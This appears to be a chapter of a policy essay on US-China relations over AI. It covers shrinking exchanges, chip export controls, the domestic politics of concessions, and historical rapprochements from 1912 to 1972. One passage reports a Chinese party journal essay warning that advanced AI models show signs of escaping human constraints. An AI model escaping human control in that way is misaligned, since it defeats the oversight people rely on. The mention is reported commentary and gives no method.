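In *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), the Institute of International Education counts 254,458 students from China, down 4 percent in a year. This includes 61,545 graduates working under Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students take jobs in their field after their degrees. The total has fallen six years in a row from a peak of about 373,000 in 2019/20, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). Undergraduate numbers have halved since their own peak. But those who still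 come are more likely to study subjects close to AI. Mathematics and computer science now account for 23.3 percent of Chinese students, while business has dropped from 29 to 10.7 percent, according to another Chinese site, 虎嗅网, in *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026).

The decline will probably continue. New enrolments from all foreign countries fell 15 percent in autumn 2026 in a survey of 809 American institutions (The Korea Times, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). Far fewer Americans study in China. The American ambassador put the number below 900 in 2024, down from more than 11,000 in 2018/19.

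Joint AI research between the United States and China grew quickly and then stalled. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but rose only 2 percent in 2021. Wired magazine counted 134 such papers among 4,497 at the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 141 among 5,290 in 2025, a drop in share from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

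Leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed, but newer talent is more likely to be in China. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that China employed 11 percent of top AI researchers in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had never studied or worked abroad. If this trend continues, fewer people in Chinese laboratories will know their American counterparts personally.

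The clearest growth is in the use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of downloads on the platform in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. The figure covers users worldwide, including American companies. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

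This is a weak form of integration. A company can run Qwen on its own computers without dealing with anyone at Alibaba. It gains a reason to oppose a ban on Chinese models, but its staff do not get to know Chinese engineers, and officials in the two countries have no new reason to meet.

### Restrictions and public opinion

Both governments have made contact harder. In May 2025 the American secretary of state said that Washington would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, although President Trump said that August that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Two later measures would apply to students from every country. 凤凰网 reports that a federal court blocked a rule, due to take effect in September 2026, that would have limited their stay to four years. In October the American government proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first application for Optional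 Practical Training. 中国侨网's *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (2026) describes the scheme as an important route to a work visa, so the fee would apply to a route that many foreign AI researchers have used to stay in the United States.

Companies face limits as well. The United States already had export controls on chips, and since January 2025 it has also restricted investment in Chinese AI firms. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic stopped serving businesses with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. But China has also made some visits easier. Since December 2024 Americans in transit to a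 third country have been able to stay for ten days without a visa.

Public opinion in both countries has become friendlier. The Pew Research Center found that 77 percent of Americans viewed China unfavourably in 2025, down from 81 percent a year earlier, and that the share calling it an enemy fell from 42 to 33 percent. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, 53 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 percent. Chinese respondents to a Tsinghua University survey rated the United States at about 2.4 out of 5 in 2025, up from about 1.9. These are changes over a single year, and most people in each country still take a poor view of the other. But the shift gives leaders slightly more room to make a first concession. On Kupchan's account, such a concession would do more to restore contact than exchanges could do to end the rivalry.

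## Which leaders can make concessions and survive them at home

Opponents at home can attack a concession the day a leader makes it, while any benefit may take years and depends on what the rival does. Gorbachev waited nearly two years for a treaty to match his troop cuts of 1988, and he was out of office a year after signing it. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) cites evidence that leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival suffer for it at home. The rival also has to consider whether the leader will stay in office long enough to keep a promise.

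### Why hawks may find it easier

A hawk is a leader who favours confrontation, and a dove is one who favours compromise. The saying that "only Nixon could go to China", after the anti-communist president who visited Beijing in 1972, implies that hawks are better placed to make peace. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) examines this idea with a model. As in Kydd's model, two states that are unsure of each other interact twice, but one state's government also competes with an opposition party for votes.

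Voters know less about the rival than their government does, so they judge an offer partly by who makes it. In a simplified example, conditions favour cooperation in 40 situations out of 100. A dove makes an offer in all 40 and in 36 of the other 60. A hawk makes an offer in 20 of the favourable situations and in 3 of the unfavourable ones.

| Leader | Offers in 40 favourable situations | Offers in 60 unfavourable situations | Chance that conditions are favourable, given an offer |
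|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 40 | 36 | 53% |
| Hawk | 20 | 3 | 87% |

Voters therefore have good reason to trust a hawk's offer. But the hawk misses half of the real opportunities, while the dove takes them all.

Schultz adds that a hawk who negotiates moves toward the political centre, which may win votes, while a dove who negotiates may look soft. However, hawks usually expect less from cooperation and worry more about betrayal, so they have reason to make only small offers, which are safe at home but give the rival little proof of good intentions.

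### Experiments with voters

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the saying in a series of survey experiments. They describe one of these in an article for general readers (Mattes and Weeks 2018). It ran in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards was a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Republican or a Democrat. Half of the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the rest read that he had changed nothing.

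Conciliation toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If it had taken advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If it had responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, while the dove still lost support. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate than a conciliatory dove.

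Even the hawk lost support at first, so a hawkish president still needs the rival to respond. Nobody in the experiment campaigned against Richards, but a real president would face opponents and a hostile press, and could lose more support as a result.

In spring 2021 the two researchers studied how people respond to a rival's concessions. They told more than 4,500 Americans that a Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power there and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46 percent if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and closed one of its nine bases, fewer than 20 percent wanted to reciprocate in either case. Closing seven of the nine raised overall support from 18 to 44 percent,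 but larger concessions did not significantly narrow the gap in support between hawkish and dovish leaders.

A hawkish reputation can make a leader's offer more believable at home but less believable abroad. Doves may also have an advantage in negotiations. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a rival has reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because failed talks could bring the hawks to power.

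Most of this evidence comes from Americans. Charaniya (2025), in *War and Peace*, used face-to-face interviews with 2,513 people in India and found that the peaceful settlement of a territorial dispute increased trust in neighbouring states. If that holds elsewhere, a successful first concession could make the next one easier to defend.

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China about a government that backs down in a territorial crisis. They found that the government could reduce disapproval by appealing to China's peaceful identity, but backing down under an American military threat increased disapproval. American pressure may therefore make it harder for Chinese leaders to make concessions. In matching surveys in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023, people's sense of threat was hard to reduce, even when researchers reminded them of economic ties.

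### Why talks often begin in secret

Secret talks let a leader find out whether a rival will respond before facing any political backlash at home. In September 1977 President Sadat sent a deputy prime minister, Hassan Touhami, to meet the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, in Morocco. After this meeting, according to Goldfien, Sadat seemed for the first time to believe peace was achievable. He made his public trip to Jerusalem two months later.

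Keeping an offer secret protects the leader at home, but it also makes the offer less convincing if Bowen is right that officials look for political risk to the leader who makes it. A secret offer carries some risk, since the rival could reveal it, but less than a public one.

Secrecy can also mislead the public about how a bargain was reached. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because Khrushchev kept the promise secret, the settlement looked like a Soviet retreat, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him in 1964. Many Americans concluded that firmness alone had worked, which made later compromises harder to justify.

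Officials whom a leader keeps out of the talks have little reason to defend the result. Sadat largely acted as his own foreign minister, and several of his foreign ministers and senior aides resigned during the peace process. In Kupchan's third phase, ministries have to carry on the policy after the leaders who made it have gone, so a leader who begins in secret has to bring the ministries in later.

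### Whether dictators can make peace last

Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Dictators do not need to persuade voters, so a dovish one can make bold offers and dismiss officials who object. Other powerful people may still constrain a dictator, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge an offer for themselves, so a hawkish reputation adds little. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Begin and Sadat.

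Begin's record as a hard-liner helped persuade Israelis that giving up Sinai was reasonable, and 75 percent supported the Camp David agreement just before parliament voted on it. Sadat's conduct also helped Begin, because it showed Israelis that Egypt wanted peace. Because Goldfien chose two rapprochements that succeeded, the cases show how such a pair can work but not how often it does.

The record is mixed on whether autocracies have more trouble than democracies making peace last, even though an autocracy's policy may depend on one person. After Sadat's assassination, his successors kept Egypt's peace with Israel. They had strong reasons to, since Egypt had recovered Sinai and was receiving a lot of American aid. Democracies can also reverse course quickly. The United States agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and abandoned the agreement in 2018, after a change of president.

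### Washington in 2026

President Trump has some credentials as a hawk because he started a trade war with China in 2018. That year, Mattes and Weeks thought a hawkish reputation would help him sell an agreement with North Korea, though Schultz and two colleagues doubted it. Critics can now attack him as too soft on AI chips because his administration lets Nvidia, the leading American maker of these chips, sell its H200 processors to China case by case. His administration has also begun an official dialogue with Beijing on AI safety, but it has threatened Chinese students' visas, so its policy toward China is not consistently accommodating.

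Both parties in Congress want tighter limits on AI chip exports. In June 2026 Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reported that the Republican chairman of the House committee on China was backing a bill with Democratic support. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators, including their party's leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference in September about Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping. The Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with China, even though a Democrat might normally be expected to favour compromise more than a Republican president.

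Lawmakers have attached their chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move in July. The measures under discussion included:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips
- the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help detect smuggled chips
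- the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment and would press allies to adopt similar controls

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval lawmakers needed to add three export-control bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. Congress had not yet passed the package on 7 December, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that the AI Overwatch Act's sponsor, Jim Banks, was urging the Senate to move. Congress might override a veto, as it did after Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.

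Most Americans support these limits too. In a survey the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December, 57 percent favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them. Americans have become friendlier toward China in general, and Responsible Statecraft, which argues for a less militarized foreign policy, says more voters want peace with it. But a president would probably be wrong to take this as support for chip sales.

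The technology industry is divided over export controls. Nvidia would gain directly from access to the Chinese market and argues that sales there keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has campaigned for tighter controls. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, though they may have other reasons too.

Some hawks who would reject chip sales might support an AI agreement, especially if it left the export controls in place. In July 2026 NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reported that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, thought a treaty might have to be "on the table". Harris feared that if the United States delayed its own models to test them, China would use the time to catch up. The only remedies he saw were a treaty that both sides could verify and enforce, or action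 to disrupt Chinese AI development.

More people in Washington may be open to compromise than the public debate suggests. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a wide range of views on China, but also complaints of "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. They promised half of the respondents anonymity and asked the rest to identify themselves, and according to The Wire China, the results suggest that experts may adjust what they say publicly to fit the direction of policy. A president who changed that direction might find more support among them than expected.

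### What outsiders can tell about Beijing

Outsiders know much less about the debate in China. According to a Wilson Center paper, censorship and restrictions on polling make Chinese opinion hard to study, whereas Chinese officials can easily follow American opinion. Xi, who has led the Communist Party since 2012, faces no competitive election, so on Goldfien's account his preferences matter more than the public's. Outsiders have to infer Xi's preferences from policy and official publications.

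Chinese companies have conflicting interests. An American ban on advanced chip sales to China helps Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, but hurts developers that want Nvidia's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. Some leading Chinese scientists have argued for international limits on dangerous AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, joined foreign researchers in calling for such limits in Beijing in March 2024.

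In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

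The essay is weak evidence that China would accept limits, because the party gave up almost nothing by publishing it, and a government that hoped to slow American companies down might publish the same warning. It is better evidence of what Chinese officials can safely say. Once a party journal has described AI as a possible threat to human survival, an official who proposes talks about that threat runs less risk of seeming disloyal or weak.

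### How elections affect a bargain

In November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported later that month that analysts saw shifting politics in Washington, new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the thaw with China. The balance between the parties matters less than usual for chip exports, because leading members of both want stricter controls. It matters more for a wider agreement on AI, which would need money for inspections and could face hostile hearings.

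The chip ban would also limit what a president could offer. Congress limited presidents in a similar way in 1974, when the Jackson-Vanik amendment tied Soviet trade benefits to freedom to emigrate. If the ban became law in December 2026, its first 18 months would end in June 2028, during the next presidential campaign. Candidates would be deciding whether to call for its renewal when voters were paying most attention.

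Trump cannot run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than a first-term president. But his successor takes office in January 2029 and could cancel any agreement that rested only on his authority. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. When President Obama sought approval for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for American nuclear weapons work. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. A treaty on AI might require a similar promise, perhaps of more money for military AI, and Chinese officials could reasonably see that as evidence that the United States did not intend to restrain itself.

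## When accommodation failed

A leader can win the argument for accommodation at home and still fail abroad, because the rival gives nothing in return or cooperation later breaks down. Kupchan's book covers two failed rapprochements, which Taliaferro and colleagues date to 1902–1923 (Britain and Japan) and 1949–1960 (China and the Soviet Union). The British-German talks of 1912, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the US-Soviet détente of the 1970s also failed. These five attempts broke down at different points in Kupchan's sequence.

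| Case | How far it got | How it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1912 | Talks about a first concession | Each wanted the other's main concession before making its own |
| Britain and Germany, 1938 | A large concession | Germany took it and then seized more |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1972-79 | Restraint in nuclear weapons | Neither held back in Africa, Asia and the Middle East |
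| Britain and Japan, 1902-23 | An alliance, renewed twice | The common enemy disappeared and Britain put the United States first |
| China and Soviet Union, 1949-69 | An alliance, with large-scale aid and thousands of advisers | They quarrelled over doctrine, strategy and rank |

### Britain and Germany, 1912: neither would go first

Two businessmen started the 1912 talks between Britain and Germany: Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg shipping line Hapag, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a London financier with German connections. In February the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin. Germany was preparing a naval law that would add three battleships and keep more of its fleet ready for action. Britain wanted Germany to drop the law or scale it back, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

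Kaiser Wilhelm II took Britain's willingness to talk as proof that his fleet frightened London. Some Americans had read Salisbury's concession over Venezuela the same way, but Wilhelm's belief gave him a reason to keep building ships.

According to a semi-official German account reported in the Press Association's *German Diplomacy* in 1915, Germany first proposed that if either country went to war, the other should observe "at least a benevolent neutrality". Britain offered only to make no unprovoked attack on Germany and to refrain from an aggressive policy. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, then narrowed his demand, making neutrality depend on which side was the aggressor. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on Haldane's mission, points out that Britain refused that too. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that any promise of neutrality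 would wreck Britain's understandings with France and Russia. Germany offered at most to build the extra ships more slowly.

Both governments had sound reasons not to make the first concession. German officials asked what would happen if British policy changed after Germany had given up the security of its naval law. Britain could break a promise of neutrality in a day, but Germany would need years to build the ships it had forgone. The British worried that if they stood aside while Germany defeated France, Germany would dominate the continent and could then build as many ships as it liked. This is a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now that it will not use that strength.

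Grey suggested settling practical disputes instead, which had improved Britain's relations with France and Russia without a political promise as broad as the one Germany wanted. This approach had some success. Britain and Germany worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, and by the summer of 1914 they had agreed terms on a railway to Baghdad and on the possible division of Portugal's colonies. But these agreements did not limit the German fleet or settle what Britain would do if Germany attacked France. Meanwhile, Britain had moved battleships from the Mediterranean to home waters and France had concentrated its own in the Mediterranean, so the two depended more on each other.

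### Munich, 1938: a concession to an expansionist state

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's 3.25 million Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to meet him at Berchtesgaden on 15 September. According to the British minutes, in The National Archives' *Source 2c*, Chamberlain said he personally had no objection in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from the rest of the country. Britain and France then pressed Czechoslovakia to agree.

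Chamberlain returned a week later, at Bad Godesberg, to offer Hitler what he had asked for. Hitler said it was no longer enough and demanded that German troops occupy the region by 1 October. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to almost all of this without Czechoslovakia at the talks. Six months later, Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

A large concession is supposed to show that the state making it does not want war, and Britain's concession at Munich did. Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, quotes what Hitler told his generals before invading Poland: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." In Kydd's model, a concession can reassure a frightened rival, but Hitler was not frightened of Britain, so reassurance only made him bolder. Britain also gave up another country's land and defences, so he learned little about what it would do to protect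 its own.

British leaders had mixed evidence about Hitler's aims. Their ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote on 6 September that Hitler's next big speech was about as likely to mean war as peace. In the same letter, The National Archives' *Source 1b*, he suggested that newspapers should "write up Hitler as an apostle of Peace". Hitler had set out his plans for conquest in the east in *Mein Kampf*, but most observers dismissed them as talk for a domestic audience. Record notes that until March 1939 Hitler had demanded only territory where Germans lived. Many British leaders also thought the 1919 peace treaty had treated Germany unfairly.

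They also feared air attack. The historian Niall Ferguson reports that in 1934 the Royal Air Force thought Germany could drop up to 150 tons of bombs a day on England if it held the Low Countries. By 1936 the estimate was 600 tons. On 20 September 1938 General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, sent the cabinet a secret note, part of which survives as The National Archives' *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*. He expected Germany to grow stronger on land by absorbing Czechoslovakia, but thought Britain could use a delay to improve its air defences. He concluded that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months.

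### Whether Britain was buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected war, and made concessions mainly to delay it until Britain had rearmed. If they are right, Munich was not an attempt at reconciliation and provides little evidence about Kupchan's sequence. Grimwood (1996), in the thesis *Aftermath of Munich*, argues instead that Chamberlain knew Britain was weak and needed more fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but that his main aim was to prevent war altogether.

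Britain's use of the time supports Grimwood. According to the military historian Williamson Murray, the cabinet increased its fighter orders after Munich only by extending a two-year contract to three years, so production did not rise. Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939, though Britain could send only two poorly equipped divisions to the continent. One of his closest advisers, Sir Horace Wilson, warned that changes in defence policy might provoke Germany.

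Germany used the time too. It had three armoured divisions in 1938, all with light tanks, and ten when it invaded France in May 1940, including three with Czech tanks. Murray also describes the German economy as close to crisis in October 1938, with petroleum stocks almost exhausted. Germany later relieved its shortages with Czech stockpiles and Soviet supplies.

Ismay was right that Britain's air defences would improve, and by the summer of 1940 they were strong enough to hold off the Luftwaffe. But Murray argues that the Luftwaffe could not have attacked Britain effectively in 1938 anyway. The need to rearm explains why military advisers wanted to avoid war that September, but not why Chamberlain was slow to rearm afterwards, or why the cabinet never discussed what the military balance would be if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and fought a year later. One minister, Oliver Stanley, did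 ask, but too late for the chiefs of staff to complete a study.

### When appeasement works

The 1938 Munich agreement made "appeasement" an insult. In *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000), Stephen Rock, who had earlier argued that rivals need similar political systems to reconcile, examined when appeasement succeeds. He defined it as reducing tension with an adversary by removing the causes of disagreement. *Giving In is not always Giving Up* (Bronchtein 2017) lists four aims that Rock distinguished: ending a crisis, preventing future ones, getting something specific in return, and turning an adversary into a friend, which is the only one that amounts to rapprochement.

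Rock compared five cases and, according to a review by Holger Schmidt, counted two as successes: British concessions to the United States around 1900 and American policy toward North Korea in the 1990s. The failures were British policy toward Hitler and American policy toward Iraq before the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Rock placed concessions to the Soviet Union during the Second World War in between. His verdict on North Korea no longer holds, because the country agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme but tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

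Record quotes the two conditions that Rock thought appeasement must meet:

- The adversary is not irrevocably committed to the behaviour that the other side wants to change. If it is considering force, it wants something that force might win, not war for its own sake.
- The state making concessions can afford, politically and materially, to offer enough to change the adversary's behaviour. A greedy adversary must have limited demands, and a fearful one must be open to reassurance.

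Rock thinks reassurance is most likely to work when the adversary's fear comes from the other side's recent actions, since that side can change them. It works less well when the fear comes from ideology or paranoia. In a passage from his book in Perlego's *Appeasement*, Rock adds that an adversary with other reasons to stay on good terms is less likely to respond to a concession with new demands.

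The United States of the 1890s met these conditions because it wanted primacy in its own region, which Britain could safely concede. Hitler met neither condition. But a government can apply Rock's conditions only if it knows its rival's aims, and it is usually still trying to find those out. Rock therefore advised treating any such policy as provisional, reviewing it regularly and devising tests. Godesberg was an unplanned test of this kind. Hitler turned down what he had demanded a week before, and Chamberlain went on negotiating.

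A state with several challengers and limited means may also have to appease one to keep enough strength to deter the others (Treisman 2004). Britain was in this position around 1900, when it gave way to the United States. Chamberlain had the same problem with Germany, Italy and Japan, but at Munich he gave way to the most dangerous of the three and lost the Czech army as a possible ally.

### Britain and Japan: an alliance without a common enemy

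Britain and Japan had not been armed rivals, so their partnership is a better test of the later phases of Kupchan's sequence than of the first. They became allies in January 1902 because both feared Russian expansion in East Asia. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought a single power there, and to help if a second power joined in against its ally. Japan could therefore go to war with Russia in 1904 knowing that if France, Russia's ally, intervened, it would have to fight Britain.

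Japan won, and in 1907 it and Britain each reached an agreement with Russia. When Britain and Japan renewed their alliance in 1911, Britain insisted that it should not have to fight any country with which it had a general arbitration treaty. It had in mind the United States, which was becoming Japan's main naval rival. Germany gave Britain and Japan another common enemy until 1918, after which they had none.

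Japan's ambitions in China also caused suspicion. In January 1915 Japan presented the Chinese government with the Twenty-One Demands. It told Britain about most of them but hid the most intrusive group, which would have placed Japanese advisers in the Chinese government.

Racial exclusion caused resentment in Japan. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the covenant of the League of Nations. Most delegates on the drafting commission supported it, but President Woodrow Wilson, the commission's chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. Britain did not support it, largely because Australia, which barred most Asian immigrants, opposed it.

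In June 1921 the British cabinet approved a naval base at Singapore, from which a fleet could fight Japan. Britain's alliance with Japan was still in force, and that same month the leaders of the British Empire met in London to discuss whether to renew it. Arthur Meighen of Canada argued against renewal because it would damage relations with the United States. Billy Hughes of Australia wanted to renew it because his country lay within reach of the Japanese navy.

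American officials wanted Britain's alliance with Japan to end because they did not want to prepare for a war in which Britain might join Japan's side. They were also building a fleet that Britain, deep in debt to the United States, could not afford to outbuild. At a conference in Washington that began in November 1921, the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping many battleships and fixing the relative size of the main navies. The resulting treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

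Japan had asked for seven tons to every ten American ones. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defenders. At 10:7 the American fleet would be about 1.4 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack successfully by Japan's reckoning, while at 10:6 it would be about 1.7 times the size, which was large enough. American codebreakers learned from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept 10:6, so Hughes insisted on that ratio. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made an attack on Japan harder.

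A separate treaty among Britain, Japan, the United States and France replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance in August 1923. It required them only to respect one another's Pacific possessions and to consult in a dispute. The naval limits lasted longer, but many Japanese officers resented them. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later.

Kupchan attributes the failure largely to race, whereas Stacie Goddard, in her review of his book, suggests that Britain wanted to satisfy the United States. Another reviewer, Greg Anderson, complains that Kupchan says little about the debate inside Britain. The debate among the Empire's leaders supports Goddard's explanation. Australia wanted to keep the alliance despite its strict racial immigration laws, while Canada opposed it out of concern for relations with the United States. Race better explains why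 the alliance never became close enough for British politicians to find it hard to give up.

### China and the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1969

The Soviet Union and China's new communist government signed an alliance treaty in February 1950. The Soviet Union lent China $300 million at 1 percent interest and agreed to help build more than 150 large industrial projects, including steelworks, power stations and arms factories. Over the decade it sent more than 10,000 advisers, and thousands of Chinese studied in Soviet universities. In 1955 the Soviet Union gave up its naval base at Port Arthur. These ties were societal integration on a large scale, though the two ruling parties organized nearly all of it.

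In February 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced his predecessor, Joseph Stalin, without warning Mao Zedong, whose own rule owed much to Stalin's example. Khrushchev also declared that communist and capitalist states could avoid war. Mao thought this position would discourage revolution and leave the United States free to protect Taiwan, where his Nationalist opponents had fled after losing the civil war.

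Military cooperation nevertheless grew. In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to give China missiles, technical help with nuclear weapons and a prototype atomic bomb. Few concessions could have been riskier for the Soviet Union, which shared a border of several thousand miles with China.

The trust did not survive the next two years. In 1958 Soviet officials proposed a joint radio station on the Chinese coast for communicating with submarines, and then a joint submarine fleet. Mao accused them of trying to control China, and Khrushchev flew to Beijing to calm him. Mao did not tell him that China was about to attack Quemoy, an island the Nationalists held. The shelling began on 23 August, three weeks after they met, and risked a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

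In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China that it would hold back the prototype bomb, because sending it might upset talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. That September the Soviet Union declared itself neutral in a border clash between China and India. The Chinese party attacked Soviet doctrine in print in April 1960. In July Khrushchev recalled every adviser. About 1,400 left within weeks, some taking their blueprints, and factories stood unfinished in a country already suffering from famine. China built its own bomb and tested it in October 1964.

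Border talks failed that year, and the Soviet Union began moving more troops to the frontier and into Mongolia. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30. A larger battle followed on 15 March. That summer Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September and agreed to resume talks, but their armies faced each other along the border for years.

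### Whether ideology or power broke the partnership

If a lasting peace depends on social bonds, as Kupchan thinks, a partnership should break down in the order he describes: hostile language, then less contact, then military competition. The split between China and the Soviet Union broadly followed this order. Their parties argued over doctrine from 1956, Soviet advisers left China in 1960, and troops built up along their border later in the decade.

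The details fit less well. The nuclear agreement came more than a year after Khrushchev's speech against Stalin, so a serious dispute over doctrine did not stop the two governments from moving closer. The quarrels over the fleet, Quemoy and the bomb began two years before the open attacks of 1960, so someone who watched only for hostile public language would have missed them.

Historians disagree about what caused the Sino-Soviet split. Lorenz Lüthi, in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), gives ideology the central role. Sergey Radchenko, in *Two Suns in the Heavens* (2009), stresses the inequality of the alliance and China's refusal to remain the junior partner.

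Outside threat alone does not easily explain why Mao rejected Soviet proposals for joint action in Vietnam in 1965. American combat troops landed in Vietnam, China's neighbour, that year, which gave China more reason than before to repair its alliance with the Soviet Union. Mao's turn to the United States after 1969, when he feared a Soviet attack, is hard to explain by ideology alone.

The two causes are hard to separate. The dispute over whether communists could coexist with capitalists was about doctrine, but it was also about whether the Soviet Union would risk nuclear war over Taiwan. Sharing an ideology made the dispute worse. Unlike governments with unrelated beliefs, each party claimed to interpret the same doctrine correctly, so each could treat the other's policies as a challenge to its authority at home.

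Most likely, differing interests regarding the United States started the break, and the contest over doctrine and rank made it so hard to repair. This supports Kupchan's explanation of why the partnership could not survive a clash of interests, but not his claim about what comes first.

### Détente, 1972 to 1979

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972 limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. According to ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, the Soviet Union was willing because it had caught up in nuclear weapons at great cost and wanted trade with the West, and the United States was willing because it was weary of the Vietnam War. In 1974 Brezhnev told Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, that their countries were spending billions on weapons that would be "much better spent for the benefit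 of the people".

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a statement of Basic Principles, which committed both countries to peaceful coexistence and equality. Each promised not to seek "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. Soviet leaders valued the statement as recognition that they were America's equals, but did not think it barred them from helping revolutionary movements. The Nixon administration still worked to reduce Soviet influence in the Middle East. The Soviet Union was also secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

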